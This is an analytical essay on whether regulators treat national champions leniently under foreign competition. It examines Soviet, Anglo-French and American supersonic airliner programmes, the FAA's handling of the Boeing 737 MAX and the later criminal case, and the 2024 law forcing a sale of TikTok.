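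Moon counted more than 226 failures in the Tu-144's 102 commercial flights, or more than one for every hour in the air. Eighty happened in flight, including a loss of cabin pressure in December 1977, a false signal that the landing gear was down in January 1978, and an overheated exhaust duct that forced a crew to turn back in March. Mechanics also found metal fatigue at the tip of the tail fin.

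Sources disagree about how many flights carried passengers. The usual figure is 55, which CNN counts as return flights. FlightGlobal and The Moscow Times' *The Tu-144* both give 50 round trips, and the newspaper also gives a total of 3,194 passengers. A weekly service from 1 November 1977 to 1 June 1978 would have allowed only about 31 round trips, or 62 single flights, so 55 single flights is the most plausible total. Spread over 55 flights, 3,194 passengers would average about 58 per flight on an aircraft with 120 to 140 seats, which fits CNN's description of the flights as mostly half-empty.

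On 23 May 1978 a new, longer-range Tu-144D caught fire on a test flight after a fuel line ruptured. The crew belly-landed it in a field near Yegoryevsk, outside Moscow, and two flight engineers died. The Tu-144 made its last passenger flight on 1 June.

The Tu-144's builders dispute whether the programme was stopped for safety reasons. Alexander Pukhov, one of its designers, told The Moscow Times that engineers quickly solved the technical problem and that the programme would have continued if the government and Aeroflot had wanted it to. Georgy Cheryomukhin, an aerodynamics engineer, complained that Alexei Tupolev himself had ordered the halt, and the designer Leonid Selyakov accused the chief designer of cowardice. Ayzatullova and Sudakov (2020), in *The history of the creation and operation of the Tu-144 supersonic airliner*, compared memoirs by several of these engineers and found that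 the engineers disagree about what caused the aircraft's problems and why the programme ended. One of the aircraft's strongest supporters, the aviation minister Pyotr Dementyev, had died in 1977. The loss of such patrons may have contributed as much to the final halt as the fire did. The government formally cancelled the programme in July 1983.

### Whether the Soviet certificate was lenient

The Tu-144 probably meets the first two parts of the three-part test. The airframe failed well below its design load, which provides a benchmark, and the state then certified the aircraft in time for a political anniversary. The certificate would be easier to defend if engineers had already strengthened every aircraft in service, although the special release procedure suggests that doubts remained.

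The third part is harder to satisfy. Grinberg blames the rushed programme on "political priorities to overcome the West, no matter what," and the order to fly before Concorde supports this explanation for the 1960s. But the anniversary explains the November 1977 date better than competition does, because Concorde had by then been carrying passengers for almost two years and a certificate could not have made the Tu-144 the first supersonic airliner in passenger service.

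The Tu-104, an older Tupolev jet, also suggests a wider habit of rushing airliners into service. It began carrying passengers in the 1950s before its designers had solved serious stability problems, according to a 2008 article by the test pilot Aleksandr Shcherbakov. The Tu-104 was a prestige project too, so it does not rule out rivalry with the West as a cause, but it indicates that Soviet authorities could rush an airliner into service without Concorde as a competitor. Rivalry therefore explains the pressure on Tupolev much better than it explains the decision to certify.

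### Concorde's tests and its political backing

In 1959 a British government committee recommended starting work at once on what became Concorde, because delay would let other countries capture the market for supersonic aircraft. Britain wanted to save its struggling aircraft industry, France wanted to depend less on American technology, and both wanted prestige. Their 1962 agreement had the force of a treaty and no exit clause, so a government that withdrew could face a claim for hundreds of millions in compensation. By 1973 spending had risen to roughly five times the initial estimate of £150 million to £170 million. Only the two countries' state airlines bought the aircraft, at prices far below the cost of production.

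Britain and France also funded, bought and inspected their own airliner, yet they tested Concorde far more heavily than the Soviet Union tested the Tu-144. Concorde flew more than 5,000 test hours, over three times as many as the Boeing 747. The Tu-144 flew 2,344 hours before passenger service, 1,509 of them by the end of its state acceptance tests and 835 in later trials. British and French engineers also built rigs that repeatedly heated, cooled and pressurised full-size fuselages to look for metal fatigue. Concorde's first flight slipped from February 1968 to March 1969 while its builders tested components and fixed problems, so the Tu-144 flew first.

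Hours of testing are only a rough measure of regulatory strictness, because they also depend on how many problems an aircraft has. But the Tu-144 was at least as novel as Concorde and had more problems, so it should have needed more testing.

Two things about Concorde may explain the difference. British engineers remembered the Comet, the first jet airliner, in which metal fatigue had caused fatal crashes in the 1950s. The builders also hoped to sell Concorde abroad, and at one point airlines held options on more than 100 aircraft. Foreign buyers would have needed their own regulators' approval, so competition for export sales encouraged strictness, as the strategic-trade model predicts when buyers insist on a high standard.

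The British and French governments gave Concorde very generous industrial support, but there is no clear sign that they exempted it from safety rules. This history also does not show any British or French inspector overruling a minister. The builders kept testing until the aircraft was ready, so the inspectors may never have had to choose between their standards and their governments' wishes.

### Why Congress stopped the American SST

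The United States initially put the FAA in charge of promoting and developing an SST that the agency would later have to certify. After Kennedy's death, President Lyndon Johnson's administration placed an advisory committee under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara between the FAA and the White House. McNamara believed that only a profitable SST was worth building and doubted that this one would ever make money. He also knew how much trouble the CIA was having with the A-12, a secret spy plane designed to fly at three times the speed of sound. He kept putting off decisions, hoping the technology would improve.

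Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966 with a design whose wings could swing back in flight. The mechanism made the aircraft too heavy to cross the Atlantic, and Boeing replaced it with a fixed wing in 1968. By then the project was also in political trouble. In tests over Oklahoma City in 1964, 27 percent of residents had said they could not accept repeated sonic booms, the loud bangs heard along a supersonic aircraft's path. By 1971 a coalition against the project included 31 organisations.

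Supporters of the American project warned that the United States would lose prestige and its lead in commercial aircraft to foreign builders. The Tu-144 evidently figured in the 1971 debate, since the file for the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Pro-Nixon Speech, Ann Arbor, MI, March 26, 1971* (1971), a speech by the House Republican leader, contains a diagram of the aircraft.

The argument failed mainly because critics doubted that the race was worth winning. Sixteen prominent economists, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, expressed reservations about the project. Opponents also noticed that Boeing had paid for all of the 747's development but resisted contributing even a quarter of the cost of the SST. Boeing stood to gain most from the project, so its reluctance to risk its own money made the threat from foreign competitors hard to take seriously.

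The executive branch had also made compliance more expensive. In late 1969 the Department of Transportation told Boeing to meet a noise standard 12 decibels stricter, which required a heavier engine and wing. Boeing replied that it no longer planned to produce the aircraft and that the government would have to pay for any further changes. In 1971 both houses of Congress voted to end the funding. The government had spent more than $800 million, and the main physical result was a wooden mock-up.

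Congress's decision on the SST is good evidence that a legislature can reject a race argument, but the decision was about funding, not about whether to excuse Boeing from a safety rule. The SST's backers needed lawmakers to approve the project's budget in public, and a safety waiver would not have required that.

### Sonic booms and the New York landing dispute

In 1973 the FAA banned civilian supersonic flight over American land, which sharply reduced the number of routes on which Concorde could use its speed. By then no American manufacturer had an SST to protect, which raises the suspicion that the United States was strict only because the manufacturers the rule would hurt were foreign.

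The history of the rule counts against this explanation. Officials were already discussing a ban in the late 1960s, before the Boeing project was cancelled, and the public complaints that led to it were about sonic booms from American military aircraft. The ban also applied to supersonic airliners of any nationality.

Concorde's landing rights in New York caused a separate dispute, chiefly over engine noise at take-off and landing. In February 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman allowed a 16-month trial of flights to Washington and New York. Service from Washington's Dulles airport began that May (SFO Museum, 2021). But the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs Kennedy airport, barred Concorde while it studied the noise. British Airways and Air France sued, and in 1977 a federal appeals court ruled that the authority's prolonged delay was unreasonable. Flights to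 New York began that November.

The federal government had therefore opened its airports to a foreign aircraft, while the Port Authority, a local body, had kept it out. The authority answered to residents under the flight path and had no evident stake in a race between aircraft builders. An American SST with similarly loud engines would have disturbed the same residents, giving the authority the same reason to resist it.

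It is less certain whether federal regulators would have been as strict with an American SST. The noise standard that Boeing received in 1969 suggests they would have been, but supersonic aircraft had been exempt from the federal noise requirements of 1968. In 1978 the FAA extended noise limits to supersonic airliners but exempted Concordes that had flown before 1980. Since the agency was willing to exempt foreign aircraft already in service, it might well have exempted Boeing's.

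An American SST would probably still have faced the overland ban, at least at first, because millions of voters would have heard the booms. But with factories and jobs at stake, the ban would have had stronger opponents. In June 2025, while the American company Boom was developing a new supersonic airliner, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. Research into quieter booms had also weakened the case for a complete ban by then, so the return of a domestic builder may not have been the deciding factor.

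### Independent inspectors and legislatures

Concorde's backers had to satisfy people they did not control, which explains the difference between Concorde and the Tu-144 better than state ownership or funding does, since both aircraft depended on governments for nearly everything. Britain and France each had a partner with its own certifying authority, and both were courting foreign airlines. Boeing depended on funding that Congress could refuse. In the Soviet Union, the clearest refusals came from military commanders, who had enough influence to reject an aircraft they did not want. Customers may therefore restrain a national champion as effectively as inspectors do.

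The three programmes offer stronger evidence that legislatures restrain national champions than that safety regulators do. Congress stopped the American project in the middle of the race, but no safety regulator refused to certify any of the three aircraft. The American project ended before the FAA, which had once promoted the aircraft, had to decide whether to certify it.

Three programmes are also too few to isolate the effect of political institutions. The Soviet Union had less experience with large supersonic aircraft, and Pukhov later said that the Tu-144 was ten or even fifteen years ahead of the country's capabilities. An independent inspector might have kept passengers off it without making it a better aircraft. The Soviet case also does not show how a legally independent inspector acts when a foreign competitor puts pressure on its own country's champion. The Boeing 737 MAX case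 bears directly on that question.

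## How American authorities treated Boeing during its rivalry with Airbus

Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with the A320neo, a version of Airbus's A320 with new, more fuel-efficient engines. Like Airbus, Boeing put new engines on an existing airliner instead of designing a new one. The 737 dated from 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Airlines that already flew older 737s could move their pilots to the MAX with little retraining, which made it cheaper to adopt. In November 2011 the Indonesian airline Lion Air ordered 201 MAXs as part of a $22 billion purchase, the largest single order in Boeing's history. The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March 2017.

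On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

The most detailed account of how the FAA dealt with Boeing is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it after an 18-month investigation that collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Its conclusions call for some caution because they come from one party, but much of the conduct it criticises took place under President Barack Obama, also a Democrat, and its best evidence consists of emails, memoranda and interviews with the officials involved.

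### The software and the delegated inspectors

The MAX's larger engines made it unstable in some critical situations, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down in normal flight. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it, and did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight. Pilots could stop it by cutting electrical power to the stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail, but Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed.

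The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, Boeing appointed "authorized representatives" who stayed on its payroll but were supposed to act for the FAA. In a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Michael Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who had led the MAX programme, told the committee's staff that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem. The FAA can dismiss a representative who performs badly, but it rarely does, and one dismissal under an earlier version of the system took more than three years.

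### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

In late 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. FAA guidance assumes pilots will recognise and react to this kind of fault within four seconds. The pilot called the result "catastrophic." Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but told the House committee it could find no record of informing the FAA.

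At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS to outsiders. An internal email warned that presenting it as a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact." With the approval of an authorized representative, they decided to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but describe the software externally as an addition to an existing system. In a September 2020 letter to the committee, a Boeing lawyer defended the meeting by noting that the team had agreed to keep the name. The committee's staff replied that he had left out the decision to describe the software differently outside the company.

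In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more control over the aircraft. Hours after the programme's leaders approved the change, Boeing asked the FAA to remove all mention of MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA office that handled pilot training agreed because it did not know about the redesign. FAA test pilots in a different office knew because they took part in flight tests that the change affected, but they did not tell their colleagues, and no one at the FAA was in charge of the whole certification.

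These events are mainly evidence about Boeing, because the FAA could not be lenient about a danger it did not know about. The FAA did, however, make itself easier to mislead by delegating so much of its work and dividing up the rest. Rivalry with Airbus gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS, since an aircraft that needed little new training was a stronger competitor to the A320neo. The committee's investigators noted that avoiding simulator training was one of the main principles of the MAX programme.

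A comparison with the written rules does not reveal leniency here either. In early 2019 the FAA office that oversees Boeing reviewed the certification of MCAS, and its draft report found no violations of the regulations. Boeing had reached the same conclusion in December 2018, though it acknowledged that it had not analysed how a false reading from one sensor would affect MCAS and had not repeated its failure analysis after the redesign. The committee's staff took the findings of compliance as proof that the regulations were inadequate, since an aircraft that complied with them had crashed twice in less than five months. If the rules were that weak, the best way to judge leniency is to compare the FAA's decisions with the advice of its own specialists.

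### FAA managers against their own specialists

The committee staff's section titled "History of FAA Bias Favoring Boeing" describes three disputes in which FAA managers sided with the company over safety specialists. Two concern the 787 Dreamliner, a larger Boeing airliner, and none concerns MCAS.

Boeing used lithium batteries in the 787's electrical system because they were lighter, but they were also more likely to catch fire. In 2006 one exploded during testing and burned down a supplier's building. The FAA set nine special conditions for the batteries in 2007. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing them in a steel container. According to Collins, managers did not support the idea and left the decision to the Boeing organisation that checked compliance on the FAA's behalf, which found that the batteries complied without a container.

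In January 2013, batteries on two 787s caught fire or gave off smoke. The FAA grounded the fleet and later required a steel container around each battery, vented to the outside. Ali Bahrami, who ran the FAA office responsible for the certification, said its staff had known about the hazards and had done the best they could with the knowledge of the time. Mike Sinnett, Boeing's chief engineer on the 787, called the battery's certification "very rigorous." In 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent agency that investigates accidents, found that the FAA's oversight had been inadequate and that Boeing had relied on flawed assumptions.

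**The MAX's rudder cable**

When an engine breaks apart, fragments can cut through other parts of the aircraft. In 1989 engine fragments severed the hydraulic lines of a DC-10, which crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing 112 people. FAA regulations require designers to minimise this hazard. In 1997 the FAA accepted the previous generation of the 737 but warned Boeing that it would review the flight controls again if the aircraft were given new or more powerful engines.

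Fragments from one of the MAX's new engines could have damaged the plane's rudder cable. In 2016 FAA managers proposed a way for Boeing to show that it met the regulation without changing the design. At least six specialists refused to endorse it, so the dispute went to a review board, which appointed a panel of four engineers and two managers. In January 2017 the panel found that the managers' approach did not meet the minimum level of safety in the regulations, and the board agreed. The responsible manager replied that the agency had considered the recommendation and followed all its rules and procedures, then closed the matter. At least 18 FAA officials, including four managers, had opposed the decision.

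**The 787's lightning protection.** More than half of the 787 is carbon-fibre composite, which conducts electricity poorly, so Boeing had put copper foil on part of the wing to keep lightning from igniting the fuel inside. In late 2018 Boeing decided the foil was unnecessary, and it built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA had approved the change. On 22 February 2019 the FAA office that oversees Boeing rejected the new design because of the risk of ignition. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision.

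One FAA official thought Boeing had built the wings first so it could later argue that scrapping them would cost millions of dollars and delay deliveries. Bahrami, by then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that manufacturers could build whatever they liked at their own financial risk, provided they did not deliver it without approval. Boeing delivered none of the altered aircraft before the FAA approved the change.

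The rudder cable dispute is the strongest evidence of leniency because the specialists raised an objection about a specific regulation before certification, and a formal review upheld it. The committee's staff found no persuasive answer to it from the managers. The battery dispute depends on Collins's account of what a colleague had recommended, but the colleague turned out to be right. In the lightning dispute, no accident has shown who was right about the foil.

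FAA managers are entitled to overrule their specialists, and the committee's staff acknowledge that such disputes are relatively rare. The staff also chose these examples to illustrate bias and did not count how often managers had backed specialists against Boeing. But a survey of the FAA's aviation safety employees suggests a wider problem, as many respondents believed that senior leaders were "overly concerned with achieving the business-oriented outcomes of industry stakeholders."

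### The risk analysis after the Lion Air crash

Eight days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond when the stabiliser moves by itself. It had already decided that the permanent solution was to redesign MCAS, and it let the MAX keep flying in the meantime.

On 3 December 2018 FAA staff projected that, if Boeing never fixed MCAS, the MAX fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes during its 30-year life, or about one every two years, killing over 2,900 people. They accounted for the emergency directive and assumed that about 4,800 MAX aircraft would eventually be in service. An FAA safety board in Seattle reviewed the analysis on 11 December. The FAA did not ground the aircraft or stop deliveries, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more before the second crash.

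The decision to keep the aircraft flying is easier to defend if the FAA's assumptions were right. The agency projected 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years, but it expected Boeing to fix MCAS by July 2019. If the crashes were spread evenly, there would be one for every 9,600 aircraft-years of service. About 400 aircraft were flying in the seven months until July, so by this rough estimate the chance of another crash in the fleet was between 2 and 3 percent. That was still a considerable risk to take with a fault the agency had already identified.

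The weakest assumption was that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. By then MCAS had misfired on two flights, both on the same Lion Air aircraft. On the first, the crew recovered only after a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told them to cut power to the stabiliser. The second flight, the next day, crashed. If half the crews had failed to recover instead of one in 100, the same calculation would give slightly more than one expected crash before July. Half was probably too pessimistic for pilots who had since read the directive. But the Ethiopian Airlines crash came four months after the FAA issued the directive, and that flight was only the third on which MCAS was known to have misfired.

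The FAA lacked some relevant evidence because Boeing had apparently not told it about the 2012 simulator test. But its officials were inconsistent about what they did know. FAA Administrator Stephen Dickson told the committee in December 2019 that the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it did the analysis. In later written answers, he said the FAA had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. Bahrami acknowledged that the agency had decided the redesign could wait. He said "pilots are part of the system" and that the FAA relied on them to do certain things.

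It is also unclear how far up the FAA the projection went. Bahrami said he was not familiar with the details. On 14 February 2019 he and other FAA officials briefed Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, and described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off." The FAA later refused to tell DeFazio who had known about the analysis. Democrats complained that the agency's answers were slow and incomplete, and according to the House committee, Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate commerce committee, described similar problems in his own inquiry.

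Some FAA employees were less accommodating. In January 2019 Boeing proposed that pilots need only read material about the revised MCAS, arguing that the software did not affect flight safety. On 1 March, nine days before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the chair of the FAA's training board agreed to evaluate the idea but warned that the change might require more training and that Boeing was going ahead at its own risk.

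The FAA's decision to keep the MAX flying fits one form of leniency described earlier, delay in acting on a known danger. The benchmark for judging leniency is weaker here than in the rudder cable dispute, because there is no record of FAA specialists recommending that the agency ground the aircraft in December 2018.

### The grounding in March 2019

On 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the FAA told aviation authorities around the world that it had no data to justify action. By 12 March the authorities in China, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Australia, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had grounded the MAX. That evening the acting head of the FAA, Dan Elwell, said that the agency's review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft." The United States grounded the MAX on 13 March.

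Bahrami told the committee's staff how the FAA had changed its mind. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing officials called with new information. They said that flight data from the two crashes showed similar movements, and that a part found at the crash site showed the wing flaps had been up. MCAS activates only when the flaps are up. Bahrami then went to Elwell's office and told him that they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA also cited newly refined satellite data.

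Authorities in Australia, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore also grounded the plane, although those countries had no rival to Boeing to protect. This suggests that the European groundings were not an attempt to help Airbus, which builds aircraft in France, Germany and Britain.

The FAA was consistent, since it asked for data and grounded the MAX within hours of getting it. But waiting for data gave Boeing the benefit of the doubt when a second new MAX had just crashed in similar circumstances, and the decisive information came from Boeing itself. By then the delay helped the company little, because only 74 of the 387 MAX aircraft in service flew for American airlines and much of the rest of the world had already stopped flying them.

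### Whether rivalry influenced the FAA

The rudder cable dispute meets the first two parts of the three-part test, because FAA specialists provided a benchmark and managers treated Boeing more gently than that benchmark required. The other disputes probably meet them too. Evidence for the third part, that foreign rivalry explains the gentler treatment, is missing. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributed the FAA's failures to regulatory capture, which can occur without a foreign rival. In the FAA emails and memoranda that the committee quotes from these disputes, no one gives competition with Airbus as a reason for siding with Boeing.

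In June 2019 an FAA employee complained in a memorandum that managers were delegating a safety assessment of the 787's lightning protection to Boeing because the FAA could not keep up with the company's deliveries. He wrote that he did not agree that "delivery schedules should influence our safety decisions." Rivalry with Airbus may have influenced the FAA indirectly in this way, because late deliveries cost a manufacturer more when its customers can buy from a competitor. But late deliveries would cost Boeing money even without Airbus, so an official who wanted to spare the company that expense may not have been thinking about the rivalry.

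The timing also does little to show whether rivalry with Airbus explains the FAA's deference to Boeing. FAA managers left the battery decision to Boeing before the agency certified the 787 in August 2011, and so before Lion Air placed its large order for the MAX. The deference was therefore not simply a response to the A320neo. But Boeing was already competing with Airbus, so an older and more general rivalry may still explain it.

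In January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787, Boeing's newest airliner, after two battery incidents, without waiting for a fatal crash. Boeing was competing with Airbus then too, so rivalry alone cannot explain why the agency waited for a second fatal crash before grounding the 737 MAX in 2019. The cause of the 787 incidents was much easier to see, since the batteries were visibly burning. In 2018, FAA officials could tell themselves that better piloting would have saved the Lion Air flight.

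The FAA also became more lenient overall. In June 2015 it adopted an enforcement policy that favoured counselling and training over fines. Enforcement actions by its aircraft certification office fell by 90 percent between 2012 and 2019, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The policy covered several FAA offices, so it looks more like a change in regulatory philosophy than a favour to a national champion. The auditors found that the FAA had not evaluated whether the policy worked.

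Every American manufacturer of large airliners has a foreign rival, so none can serve as a comparison for Boeing. A more limited comparison is with Xtra Aerospace, the small Florida company that had rebuilt the faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. In October 2019 the FAA revoked Xtra's repair certificate because the company had failed to keep proper records and to show that it had adequate equipment and staff. Its violations were different from Boeing's, and revoking Boeing's approvals would have done far more damage to the economy. Still, the difference in treatment resembles how banking regulators sided with their largest banks.

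Bahrami's career also points toward capture. He worked for McDonnell Douglas, which later merged with Boeing, before joining the FAA in 1989. He left in 2013 for a trade association that represents Boeing and other aviation companies, then returned in 2017 as the agency's top safety official. His career may help explain why the agency trusted Boeing after the Lion Air crash, but it cannot explain the rudder cable decision, because he was not at the FAA for most of the MAX's certification and had no part in approving it.

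There is strong evidence that rivalry with Airbus influenced Boeing, but only weak evidence that it influenced the FAA. The agency had been close to Boeing for decades and had once promoted the company's cancelled supersonic airliner. In the disputes described here, FAA managers responded to Boeing's schedule and costs. Competition with Airbus probably made Boeing press the agency harder, and that pressure would matter most if the agency was already inclined to listen to the company.

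### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA by misleading it about MCAS, but agreed to defer the prosecution for three years if Boeing made payments, including $500 million for the crash victims' families, and took steps to comply with anti-fraud laws. Because the FAA was the alleged victim of the fraud, the charge supports the view that on MCAS itself the regulator was more misled than lenient.

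The families objected that the department had not consulted them. In October 2022 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Fort Worth, Texas, found that the department had violated their rights, but he later ruled that he had no power to give them a remedy. In December 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled that their challenge was premature. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, recounts the litigation from their side in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

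On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused doorway) came off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department determined that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company then agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the terms of the plea and told the two sides to keep negotiating, as described in WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026).

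After President Donald Trump returned to office, the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and, in May 2025, offered to withdraw the charge in exchange for about $1.1 billion. Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) breaks this down into $444.5 million for the victims' families, $455 million for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes, and a fine of $243.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

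O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, leaving Boeing without a conviction, although he believed that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public." He said the law did not let him block a dismissal because he disagreed with the government about the public interest. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' appeal on 31 March 2026. In May, Curley (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* that the court had refused to rehear the case, saying it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal. AVweb, an aviation news site, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* that payments from the new fund for families were about to begin.

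The plea that Boeing accepted in 2024 is a useful benchmark because the Justice Department had also agreed to it. The 2025 agreement was clearly gentler. Prosecutors justified it by saying that a jury might have acquitted Boeing. Boeing's lawyer, Paul Clement, told the appeals court that more than 60 families supported the deal and that dozens more did not oppose it. He added that the company deeply regretted the crashes and had taken extraordinary steps to improve. None of these arguments concerned Airbus. The risk of acquittal is also hard to reconcile with Boeing's willingness to plead guilty a year earlier, although the judge had rejected that plea and the company was free to fight the charge.

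Domestic politics fits the timing better than foreign competition does. Boeing competed with Airbus throughout, but the department made both agreements that spared Boeing a conviction while Trump was president and secured the guilty plea under President Joe Biden. Trump's pause in foreign-bribery enforcement shows that his administration was open to arguments about competitiveness. That makes rivalry with Airbus a plausible motive for the Boeing agreement, but it isn't evidence that prosecutors acted on that motive.

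### Punishing a firm the country depends on

A government may also punish a company lightly because the country depends on it. Boeing employs more than 150,000 people, and no other American company makes large airliners. A penalty severe enough to stop production would hurt workers, suppliers and airlines that had nothing to do with the fraud. Prosecutors can pursue a small, replaceable company without worrying about such harm. Canada's prime minister similarly feared job losses in the SNC-Lavalin case.

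Dependence on a company can lead to leniency even without a foreign rival. If Airbus did not exist, airlines would depend on Boeing even more, and punishing it severely would be harder. Airbus gives airlines an alternative, but it also means the United States risks losing orders and jobs to Europe. Officials might recommend a light penalty because they worry that the country could not get the aircraft it needs or because they worry that Airbus would get Boeing's orders, so a light penalty alone is not enough to tell which concern mattered. The OECD convention's ban on considering the national economic interest covers only bribery of foreign officials, so it did not apply to the charge against Boeing.

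Authorities can respond to dependence on a company by choosing penalties that leave it able to operate. The 2025 agreement between Boeing and the Justice Department did this by directing $455 million into Boeing's own safety and compliance work. But a company may start to treat such penalties as a routine expense, particularly when they are small. In September 2025, Reuters reported that the FAA had proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations, some of them connected to the door-plug failure, and for interfering with the independence of safety officials. The proposed fine was less than 0.3 percent of the value of the Justice Department agreement.

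The FAA was much stricter about production. After the door-plug failure, it capped the number of MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month. A cap hurts a manufacturer in proportion to its sales and, in a market with two large suppliers, helps its rival. An agency intent on protecting Boeing from Airbus would have avoided this penalty, so the cap is some of the best evidence that the rivalry did not determine the FAA's decisions.

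The FAA has since eased the cap. Boeing completed a review with the agency to raise production from 42 to 47 aircraft a month, according to a background note in *Boeing taking 'longer than expected' to stabilise 737 MAX production rate*, by the aviation research organisation CAPA. The increase could be a sign of leniency if Boeing was not ready for it, and the company has had trouble sustaining the higher rate. On 27 October 2026 its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said that stabilising production at 47 a month was taking longer than expected and would continue into 2027. He planned to reach 52 a month in the second half of that year, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026). Boeing also said it would miss its target of 500 deliveries from the 737 programme in 2026. Problems in Boeing's own factories therefore seem to be limiting its output more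 than the FAA is.

The FAA has also been slow to approve the MAX 10, the longest version of the aircraft. In mid-September 2026, Boeing was still waiting for certification and expected it "very soon," according to CAPA's *Boeing confirms production updates for 737, 787 and 777-9*. That was nine and a half years after the agency certified the first MAX.

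## National security and the different treatment of TikTok and American platforms

Unlike the Boeing case, the TikTok dispute began with an American law against a foreign company. The Chinese company ByteDance brought TikTok, a short-video app, to the United States in 2018, and by early 2025 more than 170 million Americans used it each month. Its main American competitors are Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, Google's YouTube, and Snap, which runs Snapchat.

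In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the US market. Congress passed no general law on how American platforms collect data or treat children. One possible explanation is that the government spares American platforms from regulation because they compete with a Chinese one.

### Two security claims against TikTok

American officials feared that China's government could use ByteDance to obtain Americans' personal data. They also feared it could use TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos each user sees, to influence Americans without their noticing.

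The US Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) sets out the solid public record supporting the data claim. TikTok collected data including keystroke patterns, device contacts and calendars. A user who shared a contact list could expose the names, photos and job titles of people who had never used the app. Chinese law can require ByteDance to help with intelligence work and to give the government access to private data. According to the US government, ByteDance had refused to stop sending American data to China to train its algorithm.

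The public record did not show that Beijing had taken Americans' data from TikTok. The company argued that Beijing was unlikely to try, because it had more efficient ways to get the same information. In the clearest public case of misuse, ByteDance admitted in December 2022 that employees had obtained journalists' data while looking for the source of leaks. This showed that staff could abuse their access, but not that the Chinese state had asked them to.

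Public evidence for the algorithm claim was weaker. ByteDance developed and maintained the algorithm in China, which gave the Chinese government an opportunity to influence it. But the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted in December 2024 that the U.S. government had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The U.S. government did say that ByteDance had censored content outside China at Beijing's request.

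In 2023 the Network Contagion Research Institute, affiliated with Rutgers University, reported that hashtags on subjects sensitive to Beijing, such as Tibet, were much rarer on TikTok than on Instagram. A critic at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that Instagram was years older and so had more time to accumulate such posts.

### The divest-or-ban law and the Supreme Court

President Trump tried to restrict TikTok by executive order in August 2020, but federal courts blocked the restrictions. The Biden administration then spent two years negotiating a security agreement with ByteDance and concluded that the company's proposal would not remove the risk. Congress acted in the spring of 2024, with votes of 352 to 65 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate.

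The law penalises companies that distribute, maintain or update TikTok, such as app stores and hosting providers. It names ByteDance and TikTok directly, and it lets the president designate other large apps that a foreign adversary controls. ByteDance could avoid the ban through a "qualified divestiture." This required the president to determine that a foreign adversary no longer controlled the app and that the sale ruled out any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm or an agreement to share data. The deadline was 19 January 2025, and the president could extend it once, by up to 90 days, after certifying progress to Congress.

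The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025 by a vote of 9–0, as SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland* records. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law had to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects free speech. They found that it regulated ownership rather than what people said on TikTok, and that keeping data from China had nothing to do with the content of any video. The law therefore had to pass only an intermediate test, which required it to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening much more speech than necessary. The Court deferred to Congress's prediction about what China might do and held that the law passed.

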